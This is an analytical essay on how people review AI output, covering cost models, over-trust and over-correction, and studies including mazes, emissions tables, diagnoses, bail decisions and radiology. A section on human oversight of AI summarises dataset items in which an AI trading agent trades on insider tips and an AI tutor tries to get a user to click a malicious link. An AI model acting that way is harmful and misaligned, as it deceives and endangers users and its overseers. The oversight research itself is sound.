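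Where errors are hard to find, reviewers can end up rewriting unnecessarily if they would be blamed for any mistake but nobody counts their hours. A salaried expert in that position may rewrite every draft in the second case, spending 93 minutes instead of 60.

### Why over-trust looks faster

Lijo illustrates the problem with two analysts who receive the same AI draft of the 90-minute brief. One checks it against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in 6. The second analyst spent 28 fewer minutes, but the brief still has two wrong figures that somebody will have to deal with.

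In the cost model's first case, with κ at 5 and C at 600, suppose the analyst believes that the AI is wrong 1% of the time when the true rate is 10%. She checks each brief for less than a minute instead of 12. Including repairs, she spends about 12 minutes less per brief. But errors now escape in 8.5% of briefs instead of 0.85%, and the total expected cost rises from 18 minutes to about 52. A manager who measured only the time per brief would see the over-trusting analyst as more productive.

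In general, someone who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, but still checks a little, loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes in total. In this example, a reviewer who underestimates it tenfold loses 33.5 minutes, while one who overestimates it tenfold loses only 7. Lijo concludes that it is better to be too suspicious of an AI than too trusting. The case for this advice is weaker than the numbers suggest, because the model has no false alarms and a suspicious reviewer therefore loses only the time spent looking. Real reviewers who expect errors also flag correct output and sometimes damage it, and when checking takes a lot of time they may rewrite the whole draft.

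Lijo tested part of the argument on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked briefs containing nine figures. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of lost time and each error that got through as ten hours. Thirty percent of the drafts contained a planted error. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figure got through in 40 briefs. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the times in its instructions, it saved about 21 minutes per brief but lost 135 minutes per brief to errors.

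The reviewer made mistakes only when it didn't look up the relevant line, and it corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed. The amount it checked also varied less smoothly than the formula predicts. In a related test with various error rates, it checked either nothing or everything in 96% of its reviews. The experiment shows what one AI does when its instructions include the costs, and Lijo states that it does not measure human behavior.

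There is some evidence that people work faster but less accurately with AI. Lijo reanalysed a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a business problem they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got it right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and got it right 60% of the time. At those rates, using the AI was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to catch and undo. The consultants with GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or they may have checked little because little depended on the answer in an experiment. Lijo notes that we cannot distinguish between these explanations using the published data.

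### Whether people weigh the costs

The model describes what a reviewer should do. Real reviewers don't do its calculations, but they might still respond to the same costs. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments that tested this with 731 people recruited online.

Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits and had to identify the true one. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies. Participants could take the suggestion, check it or solve the maze independently, which roughly correspond to accepting, checking and rewriting. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, which is the undercorrection rate.

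In the first experiment, people who saw only the suggested exit accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). They had to solve the maze to check the suggestion, which takes more work in a bigger maze.

Other participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. Whenever the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so they could check the answer by tracing the line. The line made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but in hard ones (50 by 50), people who saw it accepted fewer wrong exits. They also got more of the hard mazes right, so they had not simply become more suspicious of every suggestion.

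In the second experiment, the AI gave its route as written directions, such as "left, left, up, right", alongside the maze. The directions contained the same information as the line, but people had to follow them one step at a time. People accepted more wrong exits with the directions than with the line, and about as many as people who had no explanation.

The third experiment made errors very easy to see by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version, and each got just a few wrong suggestions, so the true acceptance rate could be somewhat above zero. But the result suggests that people do not go along with an AI when they can see it has made a mistake.

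In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned $0.01 for each maze they got right in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher, but the same result would appear if they had simply rejected more suggestions of every kind.

In the last experiment, the researchers put a price on the effort by estimating how much pay a person would give up to have an explanation. They repeatedly offered people a choice between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits, raising or lowering the second offer after each choice. People gave up about 17 credits more for the highlighted line in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for the line than for written directions.

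Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice, not an unavoidable habit. Their results fit this well, since participants accepted wrong answers less often when checking took much less effort than solving the maze, or when the reward for a right answer rose. However, some participants in a hard maze may have tried to check, got lost and accepted the AI's exit. They would count as over-reliant even though they had not decided in advance to skip the check.

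Errors in maze solutions are also unusually easy to confirm, because a route that crosses a wall is certainly wrong. A highlighted phrase in a medical report or legal memo seldom proves so directly that an AI's answer is right or wrong, and reading a long explanation can take as much effort as doing the task.

### When corrections take extra work

Beck and colleagues ran a larger test on realistic material, emissions tables from company reports. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and gave them all the same ten tables. Each table came with a suggestion presented as AI output, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors.

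They assigned three conditions at random, in every combination:

- Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. The other half only had to mark it.
- The suggestions for the first three tables were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants learned before they began that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned.

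The researchers scored only the last seven tables, which were the same for everyone. Four of the suggestions were wrong and three were correct.

People who had to type the right value flagged fewer suggestions. Undercorrection rose because they accepted more wrong suggestions, while overcorrection fell because they flagged fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the raw comparison, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028), but the requirement had no effect on accuracy in a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent.

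Only three of the seven scored suggestions could produce a false flag, so a small rise in accuracy can reflect a larger fall in overcorrection. If accuracy rose by two percentage points while people accepted more wrong suggestions, overcorrection must have fallen by roughly five points or more, based on the rounded figures.

In Beck and colleagues' full results, the requirement led people to accept more errors but overcorrect less, with no loss of accuracy. This fits the shift in criterion one would expect when every flag takes more work. Their abstract stresses that the requirement reduced engagement and led people to accept more errors. The abstract of a revised version, published in *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, again reports fewer corrections and more accepted errors but doesn't mention the fall in overcorrection. A reader of either abstract could conclude that the extra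 work made the reviewing worse.

The requirement may also have improved some decisions. A reviewer who has to go back to the table for the right figure may find that the AI's figure was correct. This second look would reduce false flags without making reviewers miss more errors, which could explain why accuracy held up. A reviewer with a neutral criterion who only became more reluctant to flag would normally do worse on a set where most of the suggestions are wrong. The experiment did not test this explanation.

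Beck and colleagues suggest that if the drop in corrections is a problem, one group of people could judge the suggestions and another could supply the replacements. Splitting the work this way would remove the judges' reason to avoid flagging, but it would also remove the second look that may have prevented false flags.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about the cost of checking. It varied the effort of correcting a suspected error, which belongs to R in the cost model, but not the effort of finding errors, κ. Participants could not discard the AI's work and write a whole document themselves, so the study cannot show when people turn to rewriting. It also had no group that worked without suggestions, and its scores did not account for whether the replacements were right.

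### Early errors, bonuses and attitudes

The other two conditions made no meaningful difference. People who saw three wrong suggestions at the start reviewed the next seven much like everyone else, apart from a slight rise in overcorrection that may be due to chance. Three bad suggestions do not seem to be enough to change how people review, at least in a task this short.

The bonus did not improve accuracy either, although higher pay reduced over-reliance in the maze experiment. But the bonus was much smaller than the maze payment. Maze players earned $0.50 for every right answer, while an average participant in the emissions study had a one in ten chance of winning £0.75, worth less than a penny per table. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people may already have been doing their best, in which case no bonus would have helped them with tables they didn't understand.

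People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographic characteristics did. Participants who disliked AI and automation accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who liked AI and were more accurate overall, although they also flagged more correct suggestions. The attitude scores came from a survey a week earlier, which only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants (44%) had taken. The rest performed much like the people with favourable attitudes. Attitudes can't be randomly assigned, so some other difference between sceptics and enthusiasts may explain part of the gap.

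The sceptics' advantage may also come from the mix of suggestions. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured people who flagged readily. For example, a sceptic and an enthusiast could be equally good at telling wrong figures from correct ones, both with a d′ of 1, but the sceptic flags more readily, with a criterion of −0.3 compared with the enthusiast's 0.3.

| | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
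|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 79% | 58% |
| False-flag rate | 42% | 21% |
| Accuracy when 4 of 7 figures are wrong | 70% | 67% |
| Accuracy when 1 of 10 figures is wrong | 60% | 77% |

The sceptic looks like the better reviewer on the experiment's mix of suggestions. With an AI that is right nine times in ten, the sceptic would be much less accurate, but would still catch more errors. An employer who recruited sceptics because of this study might get fewer missed errors but many more correct suggestions flagged as wrong.

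### Errors that more time does not reveal

The emissions study gives reasons to doubt the cost model's assumption that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or the wrong scope, but only 31% of the errors that broke one of the rules at the bottom of the screen.

If people searched for every kind of error in the way Koopman described, and for equally long, these rates would mean that a broken rule takes four to five times as long to find as a misspelling. A low catch rate could also mean that some people would never have found the error. A person can spot wrong digits just by comparing the number with the table, but to spot a broken rule she has to understand the rule, and more time with the table won't teach it to her. Each type of error appeared in only a few tables,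 so the rates also reflect how confusing those particular tables were.

Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones, and they spent as long on the tables they got wrong as on those they got right. Although total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, slower participants were somewhat more accurate in the regression. They accepted fewer errors but also flagged more correct suggestions. Some of them may have been careful and others unsure.

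The hardest item in the study was a correct suggestion, which only 21% of participants accepted. It gave a figure for BlackBerry's Scope 2 emissions, which companies can calculate either from their electricity contracts or from the average emissions of the local grid. A person who didn't know this could easily take the right figure for a mistake. The item appears to be one of the three correct suggestions that counted towards the scores. If so, it alone added about 26 percentage points to the average overcorrection rate, and much of the difference in false flags between conditions may depend on how people reacted to it.

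## When reviewers accept wrong output

Everyone in the emissions study saw the AI's figure, so we can't tell how many would have read the right number off the table without it. A reviewer who accepts a wrong answer she would also have reached alone has undercorrected, but seeing the AI's answer has not made her judgment worse. To find out how often seeing the AI's answer does make reviewers' judgments worse, researchers have to compare them with people who judge the same items without help, and look separately at the items the AI got wrong.

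### Accuracy where the AI is wrong

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Many of the items resemble the work of overseeing AI systems. Some ask whether an AI assistant's last message is deceptive, and others ask whether a household robot should carry out or refuse an instruction. The rest cover suspicious behavior by AI agents, factual and cultural knowledge, reasoning, fairness, and which of two replies a user preferred. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on Prolific, three per item in each of three conditions, and took the most common of the three answers as a committee's verdict.

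One group worked alone, and another saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short argument for it. Sonnet had ranked the candidates, but the interface shuffled them and hid Sonnet's confidence, because people tend to defer to an answer they know is the favourite.

The remaining group worked through subtasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash divided each item into smaller questions and answered each one several times. If its answers to a question mostly agreed, the interface filled in the answer for the rater to keep or edit; otherwise, the rater had to supply one. Gemini then either split the unresolved questions further or combined all the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

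Neither kind of help changed overall accuracy much. Committees were right on 62.5% of items without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. The effects look different when we separate the items each model got right on its own from those it got wrong.

| Committee accuracy | Working alone | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers: items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Candidate answers: items Sonnet got right | about 76% | about 84% |
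| Subtasks: items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Subtasks: items Gemini got right | about 78% | about 89% |

Out of every 1,000 items, Sonnet got about 347 wrong. Committees working alone answered 127 of these correctly, and committees with candidate answers about 71. Compared with committees working alone, those with candidate answers got 56 fewer items right where Sonnet was wrong and about 48 more where it was right. For committees with subtasks, the differences were about 53 fewer and about 73 more.

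We can roughly convert these results to d′ and c by counting a reviewer's right answer on an item the model got wrong as a catch, and a wrong answer on an item the model got right as a false flag. With subtasks, d′ stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 while c rose from about 0.6 to 1.0, as would happen if reviewers became more trusting but no better at telling right from wrong. With candidate answers, c rose by a similar amount and d′ fell from about 0.4 to 0.2.

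Committees working alone correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans for the household robot. This fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose. This change is for the worse where a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

People working alone were valuable because they made different mistakes from the models. In one part of the robot dataset, they refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted. Someone who always knew whether to believe the committee or Sonnet would have been right on 78.0% of all items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. If the committee has seen candidate answers, the 78.0% drops to about 72%, because the committee is right on fewer of the items that Sonnet gets wrong.

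Nobody yet knows how to reach the ceiling. Shi and colleagues tried to choose between the human and AI answers automatically, using signals such as each side's confidence. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below always using the better of the two sources.

### What the comparison leaves open

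Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons between conditions as observational. They ran the conditions as separate Prolific studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. The raters who had candidate answers may have been weaker, for example. But weaker raters should do worse on every kind of item, and these raters did better on the items the model got right, so a difference in ability does not obviously explain the whole pattern.

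Small differences should be treated with more caution. The researchers found that, on one dataset, extra ratings from an earlier round had enlarged the unassisted committees from three members to about seven, making their votes more accurate. On another dataset, their software had discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the subtask group's answers. They corrected both faults, either of which could have produced a difference as large as the one between 62.5% and 64.5%. The falls of 14 to 16 points are harder to attribute to such faults.

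The advice people saw could also differ from the AI's answer in the table. "Items Sonnet got wrong" means items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone. A rater could still find the right answer to one of these items among the three candidates. She could also get bad advice on an item Sonnet had got right, especially on the factual and cultural datasets, where the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted raters. Weaker advice may explain some of the 26.3-point drop in accuracy that candidate answers caused on the factual dataset.

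For the same reason, we can't subtract 20.6% from 100% to get an undercorrection rate. On questions with many possible answers, a person can also reject the AI's answer and still be wrong. One item asked for a Danish film director born a set number of years after two other people. Gemini had found the right director, but the interface showed its subtasks and not its conclusion. Each of the three raters started from a different date that Gemini had filled in and arrived at a different wrong director.

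### An earlier study that found no fall

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested similar methods with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They took 191 items on which the model was least confident from a pool of science questions, long texts, puzzles and deceptive conversations, and reported results for 122 of them. People who saw the model's two most likely answers, with a brief explanation of each, were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people working alone and 37.7% for the model.

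This looks like a success for assistance, but two-thirds of the gain came from items that the model had answered correctly.

| Individual accuracy | Working alone | With two suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 46 items GPT-5-mini got right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| 76 items GPT-5-mini got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The rise on the 76 items could be due to chance, but the data make a fall of more than about two points unlikely. People in this study had fewer right answers to lose, since they got only 19.3% of those items right without help. That can't fully explain why their accuracy didn't fall, because a fall in the same proportion as in Shi and colleagues' candidate-answer group would have taken it to about 11%.

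The choice of items may explain more. Xu and colleagues used only items on which the model had low confidence, while the later study also included errors that the models made with high confidence. A model that is confidently wrong probably gives more convincing reasons, and its other suggestions are less likely to include the right answer. Neither study varied confidence to test this.

When the model was wrong, people in the earlier study still adopted one of its two suggestions 61% of the time. Of the answers they adopted, 22.0% were right, presumably because the other suggestion was sometimes correct. Those who rejected both suggestions were right 28.9% of the time. Following bad advice did little harm to overall accuracy because most of these people would have been wrong anyway.

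Wrong suggestions did harm on 15 of the 191 items. Neither suggestion was correct on these items, and most people who saw them answered wrongly, although most people working alone answered correctly. Some of these items depended on humour, such as choosing a caption for a cartoon. Others were tedious, such as evaluating a long chain of nested true-or-false statements. On 18 other items, neither suggestion was correct but most people with suggestions still gave the right answer, often because a suggestion was nearly right and easy to fix. Xu and colleagues conclude that suggestions help when they make an answer easier to verify, and do harm when people use them to avoid tedious work. This fits the maze experiments, in which people accepted fewer wrong exits when an error was easy to see.

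Xu and colleagues also tried subtasks, and the results show that dividing the work can hide an error. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini broke the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, such as how to remove weeds and deter cats. None of them involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The method gave a wrong verdict on all 17 deception items in the test set.

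These failures came partly from the model, which combined the subtask answers into the final verdict. Xu and colleagues suggest that subtasks carry a lower risk of over-reliance because people answer them without seeing the model's answers. But elsewhere their paper describes an interface that showed the model's answer to every subtask, so we can't tell from the results whether hiding the answers helps.

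### Plausible reasons for a wrong answer

In the later study, people who saw several candidate answers rarely chose well among them, although seeing several should in theory make people less attached to the AI's top-ranked answer. Shi and colleagues looked at items where Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another candidate was correct. Among the raters who picked a listed answer, only 11% picked the correct one on the dataset of possibly deceptive messages, and 16% on the dataset of preferred replies. Both datasets involved a choice between two options, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

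Xu and colleagues noticed that people seemed to settle on whichever suggestion came first. Position can't explain the later result, because the order was random and the ranking was hidden, so the raters must have been responding to the answers or to the arguments beside them. Some raters would have misread the item just as Sonnet did, but people working alone made the same errors much less often.

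Shi and colleagues describe an AI trading agent that bought shares after repeated insider tips. In its report to its manager, the agent admitted that the tips had played a part in the decision, so the dataset labels the report "not deceptive". All three people working alone agreed with that label. Sonnet argued in one candidate answer that the agent was trying to obscure the real basis for the trade, and in the other that the agent had partly disclosed that basis. All three raters who saw these arguments called the report deceptive.

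Those three raters were less confident than the people who had worked alone, reporting 50%, 25% and 50% compared with 75%, 75% and 50%. They gave the wrong answer while doubting it, as a reviewer may do when she relies on a system she doesn't trust.

Detailed reasons can also take up a reviewer's time without helping. In another item, raters judged which of two replies a worried writer had preferred. Gemini supplied subtasks with the answers filled in, including one on which reply was better overall. All three raters who saw these answers agreed with Gemini's choice, which was not the writer's. They took 57 to 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for the people who worked alone and chose correctly.

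These people did not hurry, so the effort of checking doesn't explain this example as simply as it explains an unread draft. They spent their time on questions that the AI had chosen and mostly answered. The same happened on a larger scale in the dataset on cultural knowledge. The method was designed to give people the difficult parts of a task, but Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, and 86.5% of sessions left none for the rater to answer from scratch.

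The researchers selected these examples because the raters' answers had changed so much. The examples therefore show how people can go wrong, but not how often. The worried writer example is also weaker than the trade example, because its correct answer is one person's preference and the raters did not see the earlier conversation that may have shaped it.

*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes similar evidence from medical education, a study in which Teng and colleagues gave students AI explanations of diagnostic cases. Correct explanations did not improve the students' accuracy. Misleading but plausible ones lowered it compared with a control group, and the students who read them tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. In the trading example, by contrast, the raters kept their doubts. A reviewer who has no doubts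 about a wrong answer has no reason to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

### Whether it matters that the source is an AI

We could explain the results so far without assuming that people are especially likely to be misled by machines. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer might mislead them whether a person or a machine wrote it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into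 the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They considered the range of diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants scored an average of 84.9% with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with the errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% with the errors.

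These averages include the three cases without errors. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the average score on those cases fell by about 23 points. The trial shows that AI errors can still mislead doctors who have taken a course on AI. It can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a further measure on 72 doctors.

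Qazi and colleagues attribute the fall to automation bias, but it may also be the ordinary effect of wrong information. Doctors who receive a false laboratory result will also make worse diagnoses, and we wouldn't call that a bias towards laboratories. The trial compared good AI advice with bad AI advice, so it shows that the quality of the advice matters, but not that the doctors would have resisted the same mistakes from another source.

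To decide between the two readings, researchers would need a group of doctors who receive the same wrong recommendations but believe they come from a human specialist. If those doctors' scores fall just as far, wrong information is enough to explain the drop. If they fall less, some of the drop comes from the source being an AI. Presenting the correct recommendations as a specialist's would also help, because doctors might follow one source more readily than the other whether it is right or wrong. A group with no advice would instead show whether faulty AI advice is worse than none.

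When doctors accept a wrong recommendation from an AI, the remedy depends on why they accepted it. If they trust a machine more than they would another source, teaching them to doubt machines might help. If any plausible error would have misled them, whatever its source, that teaching will probably make them doubt correct recommendations too, and a better way to check each recommendation would help them more.

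Researchers could use the same control to study school grading. Teachers would review the same wrong grade, labeled as coming from either an AI or a colleague. Since only the label would differ, any gap in how often teachers corrected the grade would come from their view of the source.

Such an experiment would need grades that are too lenient as well as grades that are too harsh. Teachers who trust AI in general would probably leave both kinds uncorrected, but teachers who expect an AI to be strict might correct its lenient grades and leave the harsh ones. They may see a low grade from a strict marker as a correct application of the rules, even if they would put the same grade from a colleague down to a bad mood or a hasty reading.

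If teachers did respond in this way, their review would introduce a bias that the AI's grades did not have. Suppose an AI marks 100 essays one point too low and another 100 one point too high, so its errors cancel out on average. If teachers correct 50 of the low grades and 60 of the high ones, 50 students end up with a point too few and 40 with a point too many. The class average falls, even though every error was equally easy to correct. A school that tested its reviewers only with grades that were too high would find that the AI label had no effect.

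This would also differ from the emissions study, where people who had to type a replacement for each figure they rejected flagged both correct and wrong figures less often, as a higher criterion should predict. A belief that AI is strict would change how much evidence teachers needed for one kind of error but not for the opposite kind, so a single value of c would not describe the teachers.

### How much the reviewer knows

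People are more likely to catch a wrong answer if they know enough to produce a right one. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on a standard scale (BI-RADS), and for each one they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

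| Mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped radiologists mainly when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists departed from 20.3% of correct suggestions and reached the right category after 19.8% of wrong ones. By this measure, they could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. Very experienced radiologists departed from fewer correct suggestions (17.7%) and were more than twice as likely to reach the right category after a wrong one. They were better at detecting errors, not just more suspicious, which agrees with Benk and Miller's finding that people who knew more about a task had a higher d′.

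The figures probably understate how often radiologists noticed an error, since someone can reject a wrong category and then choose another wrong one. Both columns describe radiologists who had seen a suggestion, so the gap between them also includes any help from correct suggestions. Even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion, though they got more than 80% right after a correct one.

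People who know little about a subject can do better by following the AI. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on Shi and colleagues' fairness dataset, which drew on legislation and medical sources to ask when it is right to treat groups of people differently. On the test portion of that dataset, committees working alone were right only 38% of the time, compared with 84.5% for Sonnet, so most of these raters had few correct judgements to lose by following the AI.

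A hospital might therefore give AI suggestions to its junior radiologists, expecting the AI to make up for their inexperience. On cases where the AI was right, their work would look almost as good as that of senior colleagues. If the rates in the experiment held in a hospital where 5% of suggestions were wrong, junior radiologists would rate about 77% of mammograms correctly and senior ones about 80%. These overall rates hide a much larger difference on the cases where the AI is wrong, which is where the hospital most needs a reviewer. Juniors would rate about 20 of every 100 such cases correctly, and seniors about 45.

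## When reviewers reject or rewrite correct output

Even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment departed from 17.7% of the correct suggestions. Reviewers can reject good output outright, change more of it than its faults require, or set it aside and start again. Much of the evidence on rejection comes from studies of statistical forecasts and risk scores, which are older than language models and easier to evaluate.

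### People who have seen a model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with about 2,400 people. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer and used application data, such as test scores, to forecast each business student's percentile rank in their class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they and the model had done. Others saw only their own results or only the model's, and a control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

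People who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Four of the five experiments had a comparison group. In each of those four, even people who had watched the model beat the human chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in one the gap could have been due to chance.

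People were more forgiving of their own errors than of the model's. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who saw only the model's results. People's confidence in their own forecasts fell from 2.70 to 2.47 when they saw their own results, a drop that could be due to chance.

Self-confidence also mattered when the model's record stayed the same. In another experiment, some people earned the bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles instead of five. They were more confident in their own forecasts, about as confident in the model as everyone else, and less likely to choose it.

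Participants in these experiments had to commit to one source before seeing its next forecasts. A reviewer who sees each output can choose to reject only those that look wrong, so the experiments do not show how often reviewers overcorrect. The data that Berger and colleagues pooled come closer, since people rejected 66% of the correct advice that contradicted their first answer.

Later work has questioned how general the aversion is. The business school model earned $1.78 out of a possible $10, so most of the forecasts people watched it make were misses. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* describes experiments in which people learned the size of the AI's or the human forecaster's past errors. The aversion disappeared as the AI's error got smaller, and people who learned that both had made the same error did not abandon the AI. The paper explains that people were quite rationally revising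 their view of the two forecasters' relative competence. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to work out which source was better from a series of separate results, which may have made the model's advantage harder to see.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports a preference for algorithmic over human judgement, and points out that people already take advice from search engines and spell-checkers every day. Three wrong suggestions at the start also made little difference to the people who checked emissions figures. Employers should therefore not assume that reviewers will turn against an AI because they have seen it fail.

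### Letting people adjust the output

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to forecast the maths test results of 20 school students. Everyone learned that they could use a model whose forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% chose it. People who had some control also made more accurate forecasts, because more of them used the model.

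An experiment with 816 people recruited online tested how much control people needed over a model's forecasts before they would choose to use it. When they could not adjust the forecasts, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 68% when they could adjust it by up to 2. The difference between 71% and 68% could easily be due to chance.

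Most reviewers of text or code can already edit freely, so giving them permission would change little. The finding is more useful to an employer who is considering removing that permission. A form that offers only "accept" and "reject" prevents over-editing, but it may lead people to reject drafts they would have kept after a small change.

### Judges who override risk scores

In many American courts, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial receive a risk score with a recommendation to release or detain. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Because recommendations to detain were much rarer, the overrides were split fairly evenly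 between harsher and more lenient decisions.

A judge may override a recommendation because she wants to release more or fewer people than the score's designers did, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues separated these reasons by comparing each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. They compared misconduct among the released defendants, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Fixing the release rate serves much the same purpose as separating sensitivity from the criterion, because it keeps a judge who is merely stricter than the algorithm from looking less skilled.

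Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show roughly how that whole group would behave. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released the entire group.

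The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that nearly 70% would have done no worse by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

Both groups of judges had a report on each defendant with details that the score ignored, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness. They used the information behind the score in similar ways and overrode the score about equally often, so the difference between them seems to come from how they used the extra details. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant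 had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. These extra detentions did not detectably lower misconduct.

A high override rate therefore doesn't mean that a reviewer is bad. Even with hundreds of cases per judge on average, the estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to tell reliably which ones were good, so a court could not have used these data to let only its best judges override the score.

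The comparison assumes that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law in this city requires. Counting only violent crime or only missed court dates gave similar results. In most offices, reviewers have several legitimate aims, so an override that looks like a mistake when judged against one aim may serve another.

### Radiologists who give the AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from past cases. They varied whether a radiologist saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, and whether she saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. They scored her answers against the combined opinion of five senior chest specialists. Some radiologists read the same X-ray with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart to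 reduce the chance that they remembered it.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists' estimates did move towards the AI's predictions. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the prediction as independent of their reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

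For example, suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by four, so she puts the probability at 31%. The AI's prediction should multiply the odds by four again, but she gives it half the weight it deserves, so she only doubles them and arrives at 47%.

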